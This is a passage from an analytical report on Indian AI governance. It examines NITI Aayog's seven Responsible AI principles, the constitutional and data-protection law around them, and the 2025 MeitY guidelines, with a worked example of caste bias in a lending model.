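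The Supreme Court went further in January 2023, when four of the five judges in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* held that people can enforce their rights under Articles 19 and 21 against private parties as well as the State. Justice B.V. Nagarathna disagreed, preferring to leave most such disputes to ordinary law. The ruling helps people bring privacy claims, since privacy comes under Article 21. But the majority did not explain in detail how claims against private parties would work, and it did not extend Articles 14 or 16 in the same way.

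Mohandas and colleagues argued that when a private company carries out a public function for the State, the State must answer for violations of fundamental rights. They also argued that contracts should settle in advance who is liable, how often auditors examine the system and whether the source code might have to become public in a court case. Such a contract would have made it harder for Telangana to withhold Samagra Vedika's code.

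Where the Constitution does not itself bind private parties, Parliament has to legislate. The Equal Remuneration Act of 1976, which was in force when the paper appeared, barred private employers from discriminating against women in recruitment. India had no comparable general law on caste in private hiring. NITI Aayog can cover discrimination against women because it refers to the Constitution "and all laws enacted thereunder". On caste, it is recommending more than the law requires. An advisory body may do that, but it cannot claim to have derived the duty from the Constitution.

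### The data protection law

Parliament has done more to fill the gap on privacy than in any other area. NITI Aayog had relied on the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019, which the government withdrew in 2022. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the government issued rules under it in November 2025. Most of the duties on organisations, including the rules on consent, take effect only in May 2027.

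The Act does less to regulate AI than NITI Aayog expected the bill to do. Under the bill, a new authority could have issued codes of practice as questions about AI and privacy arose. The Act instead creates a Data Protection Board, which can investigate breaches and impose penalties but cannot write such codes. The Act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so it might not stop a company like Clearview AI from copying photographs that Indians had posted openly.

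The exemptions for the State are broader still. Under section 17, the central government can exempt any public body it names from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order. A separate exemption covers anyone who processes data to prevent, detect or prosecute offences. The police would not need consent for face recognition under this exemption, but they would still have to keep the data secure, which is close to the limited protection in NITI Aayog's privacy principle.

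The 2019 bill also allowed the government to exempt its agencies, though it provided for rules on safeguards and oversight. NITI Aayog did not mention this exemption. *Puttaswamy* still applies to the exempt bodies, because a statute cannot remove a fundamental right. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) nevertheless finds a contradiction between NITI Aayog's language of rights and a law that penalises companies while leaving public agencies wide discretion. A person harmed by an exempt agency may have to bring a constitutional case, which is much harder than filing a complaint with a regulator.

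Several petitioners have asked the Supreme Court to strike down the exemptions. They argue that section 17 permits disproportionate surveillance without an objective check or review, and so fails the requirement of safeguards, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026). In February 2026 the court refused to suspend the law and said a larger bench should consider the case. In late October it was still hearing new challenges and listed the matter for 17 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026). Much of the dispute concerns press freedom and the right to information, so the court could decide those issues without saying much about surveillance.

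### The dispute over constitutional morality

Constitutional morality, the doctrine in the second step of NITI Aayog's argument, is before the Supreme Court. In September 2018, three weeks after *Navtej Johar*, a majority of the court relied partly on the doctrine to end a custom that kept women of menstruating age out of the Sabarimala temple in Kerala. In 2019, after petitioners asked for a review, the court referred seven wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench.

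Articles 25 and 26 protect religious freedom subject to public order, morality and health. One question, as SCC Times' *Beyond Sabarimala* puts it, is whether "morality" here includes constitutional morality. If it does, courts have more room to strike down religious customs that exclude people.

In April 2026, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued for the government that courts should stop using constitutional morality as a ground for reviewing laws or official acts. He said the concept is so flexible that its meaning depends on the individual judge (Verdictum, 2026). The government was opposing the doctrine that its own think tank had used to justify its AI principles. The concept's meaning has changed since Ambedkar's speech, which gives Mehta's objection some force.

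On the other side, the lawyer Shadan Farasat questioned whether prevailing social attitudes could define morality, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference*. Social attitudes also change, and judges would have to decide whose attitudes count. A minority would be worse off under that standard because its protection would depend on the approval of the people it needs protection from.

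The nine judges finished hearing the case on 14 May 2026 and may rule by 18 December, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* (25 November). They could limit their answer to religion. Even if they rejected constitutional morality altogether, Articles 14, 15, 16 and 21 and the right to privacy would remain in force. NITI Aayog could then drop the second step and argue more simply that AI systems must respect fundamental rights because those rights are already law.

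## The seven principles, their gaps and their later use

NITI Aayog sets out the seven principles in little more than a page. In condensed form, they are:

1. Safety and reliability: organisations should deploy AI "reliably as intended", guard against harm and monitor the system throughout its life. For unexpected harm, they should have "grievance redressal, care and compensation structures" in place. Grievance redressal is a procedure by which a harmed person can complain and obtain a remedy.
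2. Equality: an AI system must give equal treatment to people who are "under same circumstances relevant to the decision".
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: AI systems should not deny opportunity to a qualified person because of their identity, or deepen historic divisions based on religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth or residence. They should also avoid unfairly excluding people from services. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable way to complain.
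4. Privacy and security: organisations should protect the data they use for training and limit access to authorised people.
5. Transparency: developers should record how a system is designed and works, and open the records to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible".
6. Accountability: everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their actions. They should assess its risks and effects, arrange audits and set up grievance redressal.
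7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and "not disturb in any way social harmony in community relationships".

Transparency means keeping the records an auditor needs, while accountability means arranging the audit and taking responsibility for the results.

### Equality and non-discrimination

Equality and non-discrimination are easier to confuse. Suppose a bank's lending model ignores caste but uses postcodes. Two applicants have the same income, debts and repayment history. One lives in a mostly Dalit neighbourhood (Dalits belong to castes historically treated as untouchable). The bank has recorded more defaults there, and the model refuses her.

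Under the equality principle, the bank has to show that her address is relevant to the decision. It might be relevant if a large local employer has just closed. But if her neighbours defaulted because the bank used to charge them higher interest, the address mostly reflects the bank's own past conduct. NITI Aayog doesn't explain how relevant a factor must be, so a bank could try to defend any factor that slightly improves its predictions.

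Under the non-discrimination principle, the bank could reply that her identity was not the reason it refused her, since the model had no information about her caste. That reply doesn't address the rule against deepening historic divisions, which covers effects as well as reasons. The principle also lists residence, which a postcode records directly. NITI Aayog doesn't mention credit among the areas where the list applies, but elsewhere it uses loans as an example of important decisions.

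A bank can also satisfy one principle and violate the other. If it stopped using postcodes and judged applicants by income alone, it would treat people with equal incomes equally. But past exclusion has left many Dalits poorer, so the bank might still refuse most Dalit applicants and deepen the division. NITI Aayog does not say which principle should take priority.

### What the principles leave out

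NITI Aayog lists its risks, constitutional articles and principles separately and does not match them up. The closest fit is roughly this:

| Risk | Article in the paper | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or poorly understood systems | 21 (life) | Safety and reliability |
| Bias | 14 | Equality |
| Bias and wrongful exclusion | 15 and 16 | Inclusivity and non-discrimination |
| Privacy and security risks | 21 (privacy) | Privacy and security |
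| Unexplained decisions | None | Transparency |
| Unclear responsibility | None | Accountability |
| Malicious profiling | None | Positive human values |
| Job loss | 38 | None |

The paper links job loss to an article of the Constitution, but none of the seven principles addresses it. The accountability principle comes closest because it requires organisations to assess indirect effects, but only those on "end-users". A clerk who loses her job to software is not an end-user. Arguably, neither is a rejected borrower, since the loan officer uses the model. NITI Aayog had replaced "users" with "relevant stakeholders" in its list of risks, but kept the narrower term in this principle.

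The transparency principle provides for records and audits but not for an explanation to the person affected. An auditor could learn how the bank's model treats postcodes while the applicant never finds out why she was refused. The gap is surprising because NITI Aayog describes giving reasons as a key part of procedural fairness.

In Part 2, the August 2021 sequel, NITI Aayog found some of the legal support that the first paper lacked. It cited *Siemens Engineering v. Union of India*, a 1976 Supreme Court judgment that requires administrative authorities to give "sufficiently clear and explicit reasons" for their orders. It concluded that AI would probably have to be explainable if it took over the work of courts and similar bodies. But it did not add explanations to the principle, and the judgment would not help someone refused by a private bank.

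The principles also omit human oversight and the environment. Both are among the seven requirements of the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, which NITI Aayog discusses in the 2021 paper. The paper's appendix does recommend human involvement where a decision could do serious harm. NITI Aayog first discussed AI's environmental effects in Part 2, where it called the impact of training models an "emerging" consideration.

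NITI Aayog's discussion of bias mentions sexual orientation, but the third principle's list of divisions omits it. The omission is odd because the paper relies on *Naz Foundation*, in which the Delhi High Court held that Article 15's ban on sex discrimination also covers sexual orientation. A gay applicant still has some protection under the principle, since "identity" is broad enough to include him. The list also omits disability and age.

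### Social harmony

The seventh principle is the vaguest. NITI Aayog does not define "positive human values", and the requirement that AI not disturb harmony "in any way" is extremely strict.

Suppose a matrimonial website uses AI to suggest partners and introduces a Dalit man to a woman from a higher caste. They marry, and her relatives and neighbours are furious. The system has arguably disturbed harmony between the two communities. The website could avoid this by matching people only within their own caste, but that would reinforce the divisions that the non-discrimination principle is meant to reduce.

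Read literally, the principle conflicts with constitutional morality, under which majority disapproval cannot justify restricting a minority's rights. Whether an AI system disturbs harmony depends on how people react to it, so the people quickest to take offence would have the most say over what the system may do. A video platform could hide posts by gay couples and claim that this preserves harmony.

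The principle makes more sense as an answer to targeted propaganda. NITI Aayog warns that such propaganda has led to "social discord", and its 2020 draft cited the violence in Myanmar. Suppose a platform's recommendation system spreads a false rumour that members of a religious minority are kidnapping children. This does not involve a data leak or a loan denial, so the other principles may not clearly apply until someone gets hurt. In Part 2, NITI Aayog also revived the draft's proposal to research ways of flagging malicious content in local languages.

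Article 51A of the Constitution, which NITI Aayog does not cite, contains a better version of the idea. It gives citizens a duty, which courts cannot directly enforce, to promote harmony across religious, linguistic and regional differences. The couple on the matrimonial website are promoting that harmony. A principle against using AI to incite hatred or violence between communities would apply to the rumour but not to the website.

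### The self-assessment guide

The appendix contains a checklist for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. It covers eight stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use. One requirement is to calculate error rates separately for different population groups, which would be especially useful for the lending model.

The work starts at the scoping stage, when the bank sets up an ethics committee of data experts, social scientists and others. The committee sets fairness goals by considering the social harm of including or excluding people. It might decide that the model's rate of wrongly refusing Dalits should be at most two percentage points higher than its rate for other applicants.

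When the bank collects its data, it checks whether the data represent its applicants and whether any features are correlated. It should discover that postcodes reveal a good deal about caste. When it chooses a model, it selects measures to track the fairness goals and documents how it set the threshold for refusing a loan.

At the evaluation stage, the bank calculates the error rates. Suppose it tests the model on 8,800 past borrowers who repaid their loans:

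| | Repaid | Model would refuse | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit borrowers | 1,600 | 320 | 20% |
| Other borrowers | 7,200 | 360 | 5% |
| All borrowers | 8,800 | 680 | 7.7% |

The model fails the committee's test because of a gap of 15 percentage points, which the overall rate of 7.7% does not show. The bank could remove postcodes or change the threshold, then test again. The committee reviews the results before the bank deploys the model. The bank keeps tracking the goals afterwards because the gap could reopen as its applicants change.

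To do any of this, the bank has to know which borrowers are Dalit. The guide advises organisations to train systems only on the data they need, so the bank would have to keep caste out of the training data but hold it securely for testing. NITI Aayog acknowledged in Part 2 that India lacks "reliable proxies" for testing fairness, and that the government publishes much of its data only as summary statistics.

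The guide also overlooks the fact that the bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. If it rejected most Dalit applicants in the past, the few it accepted may not be typical, and the test could miss much of the harm.

The guide doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable, and it doesn't require the bank to publish the results. The bank therefore sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it. The main check is the guide's instruction that organisations let researchers and audit agencies examine their systems, but the guide is voluntary, so a bank with poor results could decline.

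### Part 2 and the Council for Ethics and Technology

Part 2 restates the principles in shorter form. It omits grievance redressal from the three principles that had included it (safety, non-discrimination and accountability). It also omits compensation for unexpected harm and the duty to assess a system's impact. NITI Aayog may only have been trying to save space, since the short versions appear in a background table and it still wanted campaigns to tell people how to complain. But anyone who takes the principles from Part 2 will miss the parts most useful to people harmed by a system.

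Part 2 was clearer about when the government should intervene. NITI Aayog recommended that the government consider mandatory rules where a system could violate fundamental rights or was very likely to cause harm. It preferred self-regulation for low risks and controlled trials where the risks were unclear.

NITI Aayog also proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology, an independent advisory body that would cover the whole digital sector. It would include experts in computing, law, social science, the environment and security, and representatives of industry and civil society. The council would help regulators write consistent rules, and the regulators would keep their enforcement powers.

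The proposal dates to NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, a draft of Part 2 that was open for comment until 15 January 2021, shortly before the first paper came out. That draft also described ethics committees for individual government projects. The committees would recommend whether to approve a system, ensure that people could complain about its decisions, and protect whistleblowers. Each would include someone from the community the system served. In the final version's advice on government purchasing, NITI Aayog suggested a panel of experts for some projects but did not mention a community representative.

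The government appears never to have created the council. In 2025, a MeitY committee examining AI governance noted that India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies. It recommended a new coordinating body and did not mention the council.

### The 2025 guidelines

In January 2025 MeitY published a draft report by a government subcommittee, which drew on NITI Aayog's work. The draft received more than 2,500 responses. In July MeitY appointed a committee to review them, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, who had contributed to both of NITI Aayog's papers.

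The committee wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), but it did not adopt NITI Aayog's seven principles. It adapted another seven, which it calls sutras, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

- Trust is the Foundation
- People First
- Innovation over Restraint
- Fairness and Equity
- Accountability
- Understandable by Design
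- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

These sutras fill several gaps in the 2021 list. Under People First, humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible. Understandable by Design calls for explanations of what a system means for its user, to the extent technically feasible. The last sutra covers the environment and encourages smaller models that use fewer resources. Fairness and Equity forbids discrimination against anyone, so it covers gay people without listing them, but unlike the 2021 list, it does not name caste.

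Privacy is no longer a separate principle, though the committee discusses data protection law at length. Social harmony is no longer a principle either, but a similar problem remains because, under People First, AI systems should "reflect the value systems of the people" they serve, and the committee does not explain what to do when a majority and a minority disagree.

The constitutional argument has almost disappeared. The committee's full text refers to the Constitution only in the phrase "constitutional provisions", in a list of existing types of law. It cites NITI Aayog's work on data sharing but not the 2021 paper. The committee very probably knew about the paper, given Ravindran's role in both documents, but it gives no reason for leaving it out. Fundamental rights still bind the State, but an official who reads only the sutras will now see fairness as one goal to balance against innovation,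 with no reminder that some of it is already a constitutional duty.

The most controversial sutra is probably Innovation over Restraint, which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when "all other things" are equal. Taken literally, this only breaks ties. If the bank knows that its model wrongly refuses Dalits four times as often as others, other things are not equal, and the fairness sutra applies. The danger is that when nobody has measured the harm, an official could mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of risk.

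The committee makes that mistake more likely by telling regulators to prioritise "real and present harm". It does propose a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report problems without fear of penalties. This would help with visible failures, such as a crash, but would do less for rejected borrowers, who may not know that an AI system assessed them.

The committee's case for this approach is mainly economic. It expects widespread use of AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and it points to multilingual voice tools that reach people whom other digital services exclude. It argues that existing laws already cover many of the risks. It also says that voluntary measures can adapt faster than new laws, and that the government can make some of them compulsory later. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer, describes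 the country's philosophy as "deployment-first".

The argument from existing law is uneven. For discriminatory hiring software, the committee lists statutes on disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The atrocities law is a criminal statute aimed mainly at what people do to each other, so it is poorly suited to a model that has learned to favour certain surnames without anyone intending it.

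The committee went further on grievance redressal than NITI Aayog had in Part 2. It recommended making complaint procedures mandatory and said they should be visible, prompt and available in several languages. According to the Press Information Bureau, rules the government amended in 2026 already provide for complaints about AI-generated content and for its faster removal. These rules help victims of deepfakes but not people rejected by hiring software.

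### Changes in 2026

In April 2026, MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries in its *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. This description is further evidence that the Council for Ethics and Technology never existed. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group, and NITI Aayog's chief executive is a member. The group is therefore part of the government, whereas NITI Aayog had wanted an independent council with seats for civil society.

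The group may take up job loss, which has no principle of its own in either list. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that unnamed officials expected it to prioritise retraining, hold consultations to identify the jobs at risk, and push for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including chatbot developers. Such a framework would be a major change from the 2025 guidelines, in which the committee saw no need for a separate AI law, but the officials were describing their expectations, not a decision.

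The government has not become noticeably more cautious since then. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reported that in September the ministry saw no reason to slow down. Its sources said the government was concerned about AI safety but that organisations already had to report safety incidents. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper had still not appeared by 6 December and that the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models.
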